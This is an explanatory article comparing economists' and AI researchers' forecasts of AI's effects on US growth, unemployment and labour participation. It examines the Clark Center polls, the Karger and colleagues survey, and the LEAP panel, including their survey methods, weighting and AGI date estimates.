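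Only a quarter of the panel rejected the statement. The typical member declined to predict either way, and Aaron Edlin of Berkeley explained why in his comment: past innovations had not led to lasting unemployment, but "this time could be different". People sometimes cite the result as proof that economists are relaxed about AI. *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times, says that only 11% agreed (which would match five of the 45 members, counted equally) and presents this as a sign of scepticism.

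Other panels gave firmer answers. Most members of the 2023 European panel told Ilzetzki and Jain that AI was unlikely to affect employment rates in high-income countries, and the rest split between expecting higher and lower unemployment. VoxEU's account of that survey cites the economist Alan Manning, who noted that some of the previous decade's direst predictions about automation had not come true. Exame reports that most respondents to the Financial Times survey expected no large or lasting rise in unemployment, though they thought administrative work, customer service and routine mental work were at risk.

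None of these answers rules out a large loss of work, because people who stop looking for a job don't count as unemployed. Erik Hurst of the University of Chicago told the Clark Center in 2026 that technologies that displace workers have historically reduced labor force participation without raising the unemployment rate. James Stock of Harvard also thought a fall in participation was more likely than a rise in unemployment.

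The unemployment rate can rise very little even when many people lose their jobs, because it excludes people who aren't looking for work. If 600 of 1,000 adults have jobs and 25 are looking for one, the unemployment rate is 25/625, or 4.0%, and the participation rate is 62.5%. If AI then eliminates one job in ten and the 60 people who held those jobs give up looking for work, the unemployment rate rises only to 25/565, or 4.4%, while participation falls to 56.5%. An economist who expected this could truthfully disagree with the Clark Center's statement about unemployment.

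In the same poll, 51% of the Clark Center's US panel agreed or strongly agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers within ten years, and 13% disagreed. This statement is easier to accept than the one about unemployment because it can be true even if other skilled workers earn more. Robert Shimer of the University of Chicago, who agreed with it, expected AI to help some high-skilled workers and harm others.

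In Indeed Hiring Lab's survey of economists, 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on US employment over the following year, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. Yet on average the panel forecast that unemployment would rise only from 4.2% to about 4.4% by the end of 2026, and then stay there until the middle of 2027. Even the most pessimistic quarter expected something near 4.7%. A headline saying that most economists expect AI to hurt employment would be accurate, but it would mislead readers about the size of the effect they expect.

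### Whether economists have changed their minds

In the Clark Center's growth polls, the US panel's level of agreement was 46% in both 2023 and 2025. This doesn't show that opinion stood still, because the 2023 statement covered 2033–2053 and the 2025 one covered the following ten years. If panelists had always expected AI's effects to build up slowly, agreement should have fallen when the period was moved earlier. It may not have fallen because economists now expect the gains sooner, because they pay little attention to the dates in the question, or because new members changed the balance of the panel.

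Some panelists took firmer positions over time. In 2023, for example, Blanchard was uncertain and told the Clark Center that apparent breakthroughs do not always raise measured total factor productivity. By 2025 he agreed with the new statement, even though its deadline was nearer.

Surveys that track expectations from round to round or ask respondents how their views have changed give more direct evidence of change. The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) reports that chief economists in the World Economic Forum's latest round moved up the dates at which they expected meaningful productivity gains in agriculture, mining, construction and several other industries. In Indeed's survey, 61% said that over the past year they had raised their estimate of AI's potential to displace college-educated workers. Both results suggest that economists have recently become more impressed by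 AI, but neither measures how much more growth they now expect or goes back to 2023.

### Ten-year questions and the researchers' dates

Most of these polls look ten years ahead or less, while AI researchers give HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042. An economist could accept that forecast and still doubt that AI will substantially raise growth by 2035.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers put the chance of HLMI within ten years at about 18% on average. But even an early arrival might barely raise average growth over a decade. Suppose income per person grows by 1.5% a year until the end of 2033, and AI then triples the rate to 4.5% for the last two years of the Clark Center's 2025 window. Growth would average 2.1% over the decade, about 0.6 percentage points above normal. That is the bottom of the range Reis gave, though he was not describing a sudden boom.

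On a strict reading, the Clark Center's 2023 statement has this problem too. Its growth period runs to about 2053, but the statement covers only growth that results from the use of AI in the ten years to 2033. It would therefore exclude a boom caused by machines that firms first used in 2042. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley, who read the dates closely, told the Clark Center that 2033 to 2053 seemed about right given how long earlier technologies took to spread.

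Taken literally, then, none of the economists' answers about growth or unemployment contradicts the 2042 date. The difference in horizon could fully explain their apparent conflict with the typical AI researcher, but not their conflict with researchers who expect HLMI much sooner. In 2023, about 15% of the researchers who answered in years gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving within seven years, well inside the economists' ten-year horizon. A panelist who shared that view and expected quick adoption should have predicted much more than half a point of extra growth.

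The ten-year polls don't cover economists' views about the years after 2042. Karger and colleagues asked economists about growth from 2045 to 2050, and asked people who work on AI the same question.

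## How the 2026 survey put the same questions to economists and AI experts

Karger and colleagues gave economists and AI experts the same questionnaire between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and members of the American public answered it too. Everyone saw the same wording and definitions, so these can't explain differences between the groups' answers.

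Karger and colleagues asked each respondent how likely three scenarios of AI progress were, and what would happen to the US economy both all things considered and under each scenario. If two people disagree about growth, their other answers can show whether they expect different AI progress or different effects from the same progress.

### The questions

The four main measures were real GDP growth, TFP growth, the labor force participation rate, and the share of national wealth that the richest 10% of households own. The other eleven included the unemployment rate, household income and AI's share of US electricity use. Respondents forecast each measure for 2030 and 2050, with growth averaged over the five years before each date.

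For some measures, such as TFP growth, respondents gave only a median. For GDP growth, participation, unemployment, wealth inequality and household income, they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, both unconditionally and under the rapid scenario. Even respondents who thought rapid progress too unlikely to affect their unconditional percentiles still had to forecast growth under that scenario.

The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues paid the economists and AI experts $100 an hour for between five and ten hours, and the superforecasters $60 an hour. They also offered prizes for the best written explanations, because they can't yet reward accurate forecasts about 2050. A few questions, such as those about US growth during 2026 and the leading AI company's revenue at the end of that year, will have answers much sooner. Karger and colleagues hope to learn over time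 which group forecasts best.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. Each runs to several paragraphs, and the table gives the main benchmarks.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, but few original solutions | Automated laboratories with human assistants make rapid improvements to solar cells or fusion components | Years of research take days, weeks or months and produce, for example, tailor-made cancer cures |
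| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | Almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Customer service | AI resolves most complaints alongside human staff | AI could replace nearly the whole team | No human does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
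| Independent work | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour | Projects lasting several days, with suppliers and budgets | Running a publishing company or film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robo-taxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robo-taxis also go off-road and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing as well |

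The rapid scenario is close to HLMI, although it doesn't require machines to do every task. Economists who forecast growth under this scenario are therefore predicting how fast the economy would grow with AI near that level, which the AI researchers' dates don't cover.

As in the AI Impacts surveys, the scenarios concern what AI can do, not how widely people use it. A capability counts only if AI is at least as reliable as the people who do the work professionally and the computing costs no more than a suitable professional would have earned in 2025 for the same time. Read literally, the cost rule covers computing but not robots themselves. A million-dollar household robot could satisfy the rapid scenario even if few homes had one, so respondents could accept that scenario and still expect little change in physical work.

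The probability question was less direct. Respondents had to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030, each choosing the scenario that best matched the world, and to give the chance that each scenario would be the most popular choice. Someone who was sure that 48% of the panel would choose moderate, 30% slow and 22% rapid should have put the chance of rapid at zero, because moderate would certainly win. *Groupthink*, a blog post by a linguist without statistical training who drafted it with AI help, objects that questions like this are mental gymnastics for the general public. The complaint is fair, and a specialist in a hurry could also get the question wrong. But without a panel or some other judge, nobody could settle in 2030 which scenario had come true.

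#### Software and robots together

Karger and colleagues told respondents that progress could be uneven and asked for the best overall match. Someone who expected superhuman AI programmers but clumsy robots by 2030 might reasonably choose either the moderate or the rapid scenario. Respondents could therefore consider rapid progress in software much more likely than the rapid scenario. They may also have pictured different technology when they made forecasts for the same scenario.

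Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think its effect was limited. In the written explanations, most people who departed from the scenario text assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics than it described. This shared pattern is some evidence that they weren't imagining very different worlds. It also means that some forecasts labeled "rapid" are based on weaker robots than the text specifies and probably understate how the full scenario would affect growth.

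The scenarios have no upper limit either. Respondents who expected AI to go far beyond the rapid benchmarks had to use the same "rapid" category as those who expected AI only just to reach them. *Groupthink* raises the opposite concern, that even the slow scenario is too optimistic. Karger and colleagues had told respondents that reasonable people might disagree with the labels. The labels matter little to a conditional forecast if respondents base it on the scenario descriptions.

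#### The years before and after

The dates make the 2030 forecasts a weak test of how respondents think very capable AI would affect the economy. The first growth period ends at the beginning of 2030, but the scenarios describe the end of that year. Respondents who assumed rapid progress could expect much of it to come during 2030, too late to affect the growth they were forecasting. About a year of the five-year period had also passed by the time they answered.

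The forecasts for 2045–2050 are a better test, but the scenarios stop fourteen years before that period begins. One of the superforecasters who took part discusses the consequences in a blog post, *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). FRI is the Forecasting Research Institute, where several of the survey's authors work. He expected machines to replace most human labor during the 2030s under both the moderate and the rapid scenario. His dates for the two scenarios differed by a couple of years, and what he expected for 2050 hardly changed. He suspects that many others assumed AI would stop improving soon after 2030.

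The instructions allow respondents to assume either that AI keeps progressing in the 2030s or that it plateaus. If AI experts tended to assume continued progress and economists tended to assume a plateau, their forecasts for the same scenario would differ even if they agreed about economics.

*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* also quotes an economist who explained that growth in 2045–2050 would be much lower if businesses had finished adopting AI by 2045. At least one respondent therefore considered that a boom might fall between the two forecast periods.

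The superforecaster also objects that it makes little sense to separate AI's abilities from their diffusion when forecasting more than ten years ahead. AI that could found and run companies would not have to wait for existing firms to adopt it. This is a strong reason to expect faster diffusion under the rapid scenario than in the past. It is a weaker criticism of the survey's design, because the instructions didn't stop respondents from assuming faster diffusion when they forecast growth, though he suspects that most of them didn't think about it.

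### Who took part

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3%) completed the survey. A later check of their qualifications removed 26, leaving 69 economists, 27 AI company staff and 25 AI policy researchers. Of the 54 superforecasters invited, 38 took part, as did 401 members of the public. The experts' response rate was well below those of the last two AI Impacts rounds, as might be expected for a task that takes a full working day.

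#### The economists

Every economist in the final sample had a doctorate in economics or a related field and worked as an economist for an organization in a member country of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. They also needed either a post at a top-100 economics institution or a minimum number of citations, which was 300 for most of them. Karger and colleagues recruited 43 for work on growth or technological change and 24 for work on AI, and one paper on the subject was enough to qualify.

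They had also hoped to include 50 well-known economists but got two, after inviting every winner of the Nobel Prize in economics and every current and former member of the Clark Center's US panel. The results therefore come from people who have written about growth, technology or AI, and can't show what the profession's most prominent members think. It's hard to guess how this affects the forecasts, because economists who specialize in AI may be more impressed by it than others are, but those who specialize in growth know how steady US growth has been through earlier waves of invention.

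The economists who accepted also differed from the ones Karger and colleagues had invited:

| | Took part | Invited |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 years old | 59% | 36% |
| More than 20 years of experience | 26% | 57% |
| Based in Europe | 60% | 41% |
| Based in North America | 35% | 55% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 10% | 26% |

So a mostly European group was forecasting the American economy. This matters less than it would in a poll about next year's growth, because the main uncertainty is about a technology available in both Europe and the United States. But the forecasts also depend on American demographic trends, immigration and labor law, which Europeans may know less about.

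#### The AI experts

To survey company staff, Karger and colleagues listed engineers and researchers at firms with the largest or best-performing language models, and at the 30 private AI companies that had raised the most money. The lists had 2,209 names, including duplicates, and 30 people completed the survey. The policy researchers came from American think tanks and similar organizations, and made up almost half of the combined group of AI experts.

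*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* suggests that the company staff who took part may have been those who expected least from AI. Its author had imagined that a typical AI expert would forecast growth five or ten times higher for 2050. His explanation is plausible, since someone who expects to help transform the world within a few years may not want to spend a day on a questionnaire for $800. But people who worry about AI and jobs would have had a particular reason to take part, and they could have pushed the results the other way. The author is also far from neutral about the size of the forecasts, having predicted growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050 in a related survey by the same institute.

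Karger and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out this bias. They advise readers to treat the AI experts' results as describing the people who took part, not AI companies and think tanks in general. They also say their sample "partially captured" the view that AI will transform the economy quickly.

The survey's main growth results use answers from only 47 AI experts. Even if they were a random sample from a large population, the usual 95% confidence interval for that population's median would run from the 17th-lowest answer to the 31st-lowest, and these can be far apart when opinions vary widely. Reporting company staff and policy researchers separately would increase the uncertainty, which is a good reason to combine them, but the combined median may describe neither group well.

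### What the weighting changes

Some kinds of economist were more likely than others to decline, so Karger and colleagues gave each economist a weight based on experience and continent. Economists with more than 20 years of experience made up 26% of the sample but 57% of those invited, so matching on experience alone would multiply their weight by 57/26, or about 2.2. North Americans made up 35% of the sample but 55% of those invited, so matching on continent alone would multiply their weight by 55/35, or about 1.6. With both corrections, an experienced North American would count as about 3.4 people, while a European with ten years of experience or less would count as about a third of a person.

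Experience and continent may be related, so simply multiplying their weights wouldn't be quite right. Karger and colleagues instead used a standard method called raking, which adjusts for one characteristic, then the other, and repeats until the weighted sample matches the invited group on both. The economist with the largest weight counted as 4.2 people and the one with the smallest as 0.3.

The table shows how the economists' median forecasts would change without the weights, or without the checks for contradictory answers.

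| Economists' median forecast | Published | Without weights | Without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2045–2050, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth in 2045–2050, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Participation in 2050, unconditional | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.8% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 58.0% | 55.5% |

Weighting the responses changes the forecasts under rapid progress, but not the forecast of 2.5% growth in the late 2040s, which contrasts most with the AI researchers' dates. Experienced and North American economists seem to expect very capable AI to add less to growth but to reduce labor force participation more.

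Karger and colleagues reply that these shifts lie well inside the range between the 10th and 90th percentile forecasts. That is true but not very reassuring, because the range measures how unsure forecasters are about the future, not how far the sample's median might be from the median of everyone invited. For comparing groups, it is more useful to judge the shifts against the gap between the groups' medians. The AI experts' median forecast for growth in 2045–2050 under rapid progress is 5.3%, so the weights widen the gap with economists from 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

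Karger and colleagues have so far applied the weighting only to economists. The published gap therefore compares economists weighted to resemble the invited group with an unweighted group of AI experts who accepted. Weighting the AI experts too might widen the gap further or narrow it, but it couldn't remove the bias that the superforecaster suspects, which would come from differences in opinion between people of the same age, experience and employer.

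### Contradictory answers

An unconditional forecast has to fall within the range of the forecasts for the three scenarios, because the scenarios are meant to cover every possibility. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 2.5% and 3.5% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios can't consistently expect 4% overall. Karger and colleagues checked for this and six other warning signs, then emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers showed them, inviting them to reconsider but making clear that they didn't have to change anything. If the contradiction remained, the researchers dropped that person's forecasts for that measure.

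These checks had little effect on the economists' forecasts, as the table shows. They also had little effect on those of the AI experts, whose median forecast for growth in 2045–2050 under rapid progress was 5.4% before the checks. Overall, the checks made the growth forecasts slightly more cautious.

After the consistency checks, the main growth results include 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public, whom Karger and colleagues did not contact for corrections. *Groupthink* argues that such checks select for statistical literacy, and these figures support that. It also notes that members of the public received a flat $30 or $40, while the briefest expert response earned $500. But the checks only lowered the public's median forecast for growth in 2045–2050 from 3.0% to 2.8%, so the people who contradicted themselves can't have held very different views on average.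 None of this affects the comparison between economists and AI experts.

Two of the other warning signs could have affected the results. Karger and colleagues emailed respondents to check growth forecasts above 30% a year, and any forecast in which AI progress moved a measure in the opposite direction from the one that more than 85% of respondents expected. The first rule was meant to catch typing errors, but it would also have caught a sincere forecast of 32%. Asking respondents whether they meant an answer nudges them towards a more conventional one. A few extreme answers barely affect a median, so the small change in the medians doesn't show whether anyone changed a sincere forecast in response.

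### The numbers on the screen

Next to each economic question, respondents saw a chart of the measure's history. For GDP, the chart's latest five-year average was 2.4% a year. The instructions below the chart explained annualized growth using an example with years of 2.5% and 2.9% growth. The median economist then forecast 2.5% for both periods.

Anchoring is the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen, even when that number should have little influence. Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have relied too much on the charts, and suggest this as one reason the forecasts fall short of what some people in the AI industry predict. The superforecaster likewise thinks others relied too much on the most familiar historical rates.

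The charts can't fully explain the economists' caution, because the usual official and private projections are lower still, at about 2%, and come from people who never saw the questionnaire. If economists would otherwise have started from those projections, the chart may have raised their answers a little. It is also reasonable for a forecaster to rely on history after thinking about it. US growth has stayed within a fairly narrow range for decades, and economists gave reasons for expecting this to continue, chiefly that earlier technologies spread slowly.

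Before judging the scenarios, respondents also saw average estimates from an earlier panel of 361 experts, who had predicted what share of a future panel would choose each one. The averages were 30% for slow, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. Respondents don't seem to have simply copied these figures, since economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%.

Anchoring could still distort the comparison between the groups. Economists already know roughly how fast the US economy grows, so they learn little from a chart. An engineer at an AI company may never have thought about growth rates and would have more reason to start from the number on the chart. If so, the charts moved the AI experts' forecasts closer to the economists', and the survey understates the gap between them. Karger and colleagues could measure the effect by repeating the growth question with the chart hidden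 from a random half of each group.

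## A panel of economists and computer scientists that repeats the questions

The AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey were company staff and policy researchers, so we can't use it to compare economists with academic AI researchers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes both economists and computer scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed this panel roughly once a month since June 2025, repeating some questions to see whether members have changed their minds. In February 2026, the panel also answered the main questions from Karger and colleagues' survey.

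### Who is on the panel

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe how they recruited the members and report the results of the first three rounds. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of those rounds.

| Profession | Members | Main sources of names |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited AI researchers, authors of top-rated papers at leading AI conferences |
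| Economists | 68 | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, people at economics conferences on AI, the Clark Center's US panel |
| AI company staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models, employees of the best-funded AI companies |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Research staff at think tanks and similar institutions |

Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answered the questions. Forty-one of the computer scientists are professors, and ten are among the 200 most cited authors in AI. AI Impacts invites anyone who has recently published at one of its six venues, so LEAP's sample of AI researchers is probably more senior, though far smaller. About one in twelve of the computer scientists on the recruiting lists took part, the same rate as for economists.

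Each round has five or six questions and takes the median expert 44 minutes, compared with an average of eight hours for Karger and colleagues' questionnaire. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of answers and can win prizes for accurate forecasts. Murphy and colleagues plan to continue the panel for at least three years.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about the risks of advanced AI, made up 28% of participants, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% of participants worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues corrected for both differences with the same kind of weighting that Karger and colleagues used for their economists, and the results barely changed. The number of experts fell by 23% between the first and second rounds as members dropped out, and by February 2026 the panel had 54 economists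 and 51 computer scientists.

### Expectations about AI itself

In 2025 the median expert on the panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of all US work hours in 2030, up from an estimated 4.1% in November 2024. A quarter of experts gave a median forecast of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more. (The questionnaire showed an older estimate of 2% as the starting point, so members may have thought they were predicting a ninefold increase, when 18% is only about four times the newer estimate.)

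Murphy and colleagues wanted to know how much of this spread was disagreement and how much was the uncertainty that each expert admitted to. They fitted a probability curve to each person's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and then split the variance, a measure of spread, into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

For work hours in 2030, uncertainty made up 53% of the total and disagreement 47%. Across all questions of this type, the shares were 49% and 51% respectively. So experts disagree a great deal, and their professions might explain some of it.

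Murphy and colleagues found little sign of this. They took 68 forecasts from 14 questions about AI's abilities, use and impact, including the one about work hours, and compared all six pairs of the four professions on each forecast. Of the 408 comparisons, only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. They conclude that there are "no discernible differences" between the professions, and that this casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI progress. All four professions also gave similar answers about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

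At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 20 significant results in 408 comparisons, fewer than the 32 found. But many of the comparisons overlap because they use the same people's answers about different dates or percentiles of one question, so it's hard to tell whether the excess is due to more than chance.

A bigger problem, which Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, is that the groups are small. The second round included 63 computer scientists and 60 economists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Suppose one person is repeatedly picked at random from each group and their forecasts are compared. With groups this small, one profession would have to give the higher forecast in about 60% of the comparisons for the difference to be statistically significant. For the tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the true figure would have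 to be about 65%. The tests could therefore miss a moderate difference between economists and computer scientists. The total of 32 also covers all six pairs of professions, and only one of those pairs matters here.

None of the 14 questions was about economic growth. Murphy and colleagues also left employment out of these tests, because it isn't obvious whether more AI progress would mean more jobs or fewer. The median expert forecast that the number of US white-collar jobs would grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of 4% or more.

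### The same questions about growth

In the February 2026 round, panel members answered a shortened version of Karger and colleagues' survey, with the same three scenarios of AI progress and measures of growth, labor force participation and wealth inequality. The table compares their median forecasts with those of the economists in the original survey.

| Median forecast | Economists, original survey | Economists, LEAP | Computer scientists, LEAP |
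|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the slow scenario | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Weight on the rapid scenario | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Growth in 2025–2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Growth in 2025–2030, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Growth in 2045–2050, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Growth in 2045–2050, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Participation in 2050, unconditional | 58.3% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
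| Participation in 2050, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Richest 10%'s share of wealth in 2050, rapid scenario | 80.0% | 80.0% | 84.7% |

Within LEAP, the computer scientists gave the rapid scenario slightly less weight than the economists did, and the two groups had the same median forecast for growth in the late 2040s. When researchers asked these AI specialists the economists' question, their typical answer was very different from what a reader might infer from a 2042 date for HLMI.

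The two groups differ more in their upper quartiles than in their medians, though. A quarter of the computer scientists expected growth of at least 5.0% in 2045–2050, while a quarter of the economists expected at least 3.4%. The median computer scientist's 90th percentile was only slightly higher than the median economist's (6.1% and 5.7%), so the difference comes mainly from a bullish minority of computer scientists.

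Under rapid progress, the gap between the two groups is wider and also appears in their medians. The median computer scientist expected growth of 5.5% in 2045–2050, compared with 4.0% for the median economist, and a quarter of the computer scientists expected at least 10%. The computer scientists also expected a larger fall in participation, to 50% by 2050, and a quarter of them expected it to fall to 30% or less. Even so, the median computer scientist's 90th percentile for growth was 9.8%, about a third of the 30% mark for explosive growth.

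With about fifty people in each group, some of this could be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the spread of the answers, the 1.5-point gap in growth for 2045–2050 has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The 2-point gap for the years to 2030 has a margin of about 1.6 points, so it is less likely to be due to chance. The computer scientists' forecasts for participation and wealth point in the same direction, but they come from the same people, so they aren't separate evidence.

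#### More weight on rapid progress, similar growth

LEAP's economists put twice as much weight on the rapid scenario as the economists in the original survey. The panel's company staff and policy researchers also gave it more weight than Karger and colleagues' AI experts did, with a median of 23% compared with 15%. Karger and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the samples differ and because the LEAP round ran from 9 February to 2 March 2026, while some respondents to the original survey had answered as early as October 2025.

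A third possibility is the wording of the question. When LEAP first presented these scenarios in 2025, it asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Karger and colleagues asked about a scenario's chance of getting the most votes, which can be almost zero even if the scenario gets 23% of them.

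Karger and colleagues describe the February round as an abridged version of their survey, so LEAP's members probably saw the survey's wording. If LEAP instead kept its older version of the question, that would explain part of the difference. The middle half of LEAP's economists gave the slow scenario between 15% and 40%, compared with 17% to 60% in the original survey. The narrower range is a hint that LEAP used the older version, because forecasts of vote shares tend to be less extreme than forecasts of who will win.

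Whatever the reason for the extra weight, it made little difference to the economic forecasts. The economists' medians in the two surveys are within half a percentage point of each other for growth and within two points for participation. This is less surprising than it looks. In the original survey the median economist expected growth in 2045–2050 of 2.0% under slow progress and 3.5% under rapid progress. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one therefore raises expected growth by

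0.10 × (3.5% − 2.0%) = 0.15 percentage points,

which would disappear in the rounding that most respondents use. Economists with these conditional forecasts could become much more confident about AI, and their forecasts for growth would hardly show it.

### A one-in-three chance of another Industrial Revolution

The panel has also answered a question that comes close to asking about transformative economic impact. The question uses the writer Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale", which ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), the printing press and the Industrial Revolution at level 9 (the millennium), and the rise of humans at level 10.

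In the first round, in the summer of 2025, experts on average gave AI a 32% chance of reaching at least level 9 by 2040. When experts answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the average was 35%, made up of 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These changes were modest given nine months of rapid AI progress, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

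A 35% chance of something as important as the Industrial Revolution seems hard to reconcile with a growth forecast of 3.0%, which was also the median for all of LEAP's experts. Suppose the hypothetical forecaster from earlier expects growth of around 2.5% in ordinary times and sees a 35% chance of a boom with growth around 7.5%. His median would be 3.4%, close to the panel's. But his 90th percentile would be 8.2%, while the median expert on the panel gave 6.0%.

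Many members therefore seem to expect AI to matter enormously without expecting growth of 7.5%, though the comparison is loose, since 35% is an average and 6.0% is a median. These views are consistent because the scale measures the effect on society, and the printing press is on it for reasons other than raising GDP. The Industrial Revolution unfolded over generations, at growth rates that would look ordinary today. Members may also expect the biggest effects before 2045 or after 2050.

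### The panel's date for AGI

In the same round, the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did.

The median expert gave an 80% chance. If it happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's article on the round reports the experts as one group, without separate dates for economists and computer scientists.

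The panel's 2050 date and the 2042 date for HLMI come from questions that are too different to compare, so they don't show that a panel with economists on it is eight years more cautious than AI researchers.

| | HLMI, AI Impacts | AGI, LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
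| Cost | Lower than human workers' | Up to five times as much as human labor |
| What has to happen | It becomes feasible | A system is on sale, and most panelists agree that it qualifies |
| Assumption behind the date | No major disruption to science | Agreement comes before 2100 |

The definition of AGI is demanding, because a system that fell short in a single mainly non-physical occupation would not qualify. A footnote to the article gives an even stricter definition, under which AI would have to beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In other ways AGI is easier to reach than HLMI, because it needs no robots, can cost more than a person, and can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job. Panelists might also take years to agree that a system had met the definition, particularly if it did well in some occupations few of them knew much about.

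The last row of the table changes the date, because 2050 is the median only if agreement comes before 2100. If the chance of that is 80%, the chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between its 50% mark (2050) and its 75% mark (2065). The date by which the experts give agreement an even chance is therefore about 2058. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from two questions, but it is the nearest equivalent to the way AI Impacts reports its dates.

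AI Impacts also averages respondents' curves, while the LEAP figures are medians. The respondents whose forecasts produced the 2042 date answered sixteen months earlier. Adjusting for some of these differences would move the LEAP date closer to the HLMI date and adjusting for others would move it further away, so we can't tell from the two dates which group expects faster progress.

### How the forecasts have turned out

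The panel's questions have precise rules for judging outcomes, so readers will eventually be able to see who forecasts best. Early results suggest that experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, provided one of the first tests of the panel's forecasts. In the summer of 2025, the median expert forecast that the best AI model would solve 31% of the problems by the end of that year, while members of the public forecast 27%. The typical expert saw a one-in-four chance that the model would solve more than 41%. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, puts the result at 40.7% in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, its review of a different survey. If both surveys used the same set of problems, the result was near the top of the range that the typical LEAP expert considered likely.

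Another test came from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can handle. Its 80% time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the spring 2026 round opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3.1 hours. The record had already risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert forecast by the end of the year.

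The same pattern appears in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier project of the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, around 80 superforecasters and a small group of experts made forecasts about AI. Murphy and colleagues report that both groups significantly underestimated progress up to 2025, although the experts were more optimistic.

Forecasters elsewhere have done better. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The same respondents underestimated progress on a test of computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and a test of cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual), but overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

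None of these results are given separately for economists and computer scientists. Murphy and colleagues intend to compare the two professions' accuracy as more questions reach their deadlines. If the two groups do expect similar AI progress, they have probably made similar mistakes.

Growth forecasts depend on beliefs about how fast organizations such as hospitals and construction firms will change the way they work, as well as on beliefs about AI. Benchmarks test only the beliefs about AI, so a poor record of predicting them does not discredit a growth forecast. If an economist expected AI to reach some level in 2030 and it did so in 2026, she would have to bring forward the effect on GDP she expected from it. But if she had expected that level of AI to add only a few tenths of a point to growth, her growth forecast would barely change. A computer scientist who predicted every benchmark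 correctly could still be wrong about how fast hospitals and construction firms will change.

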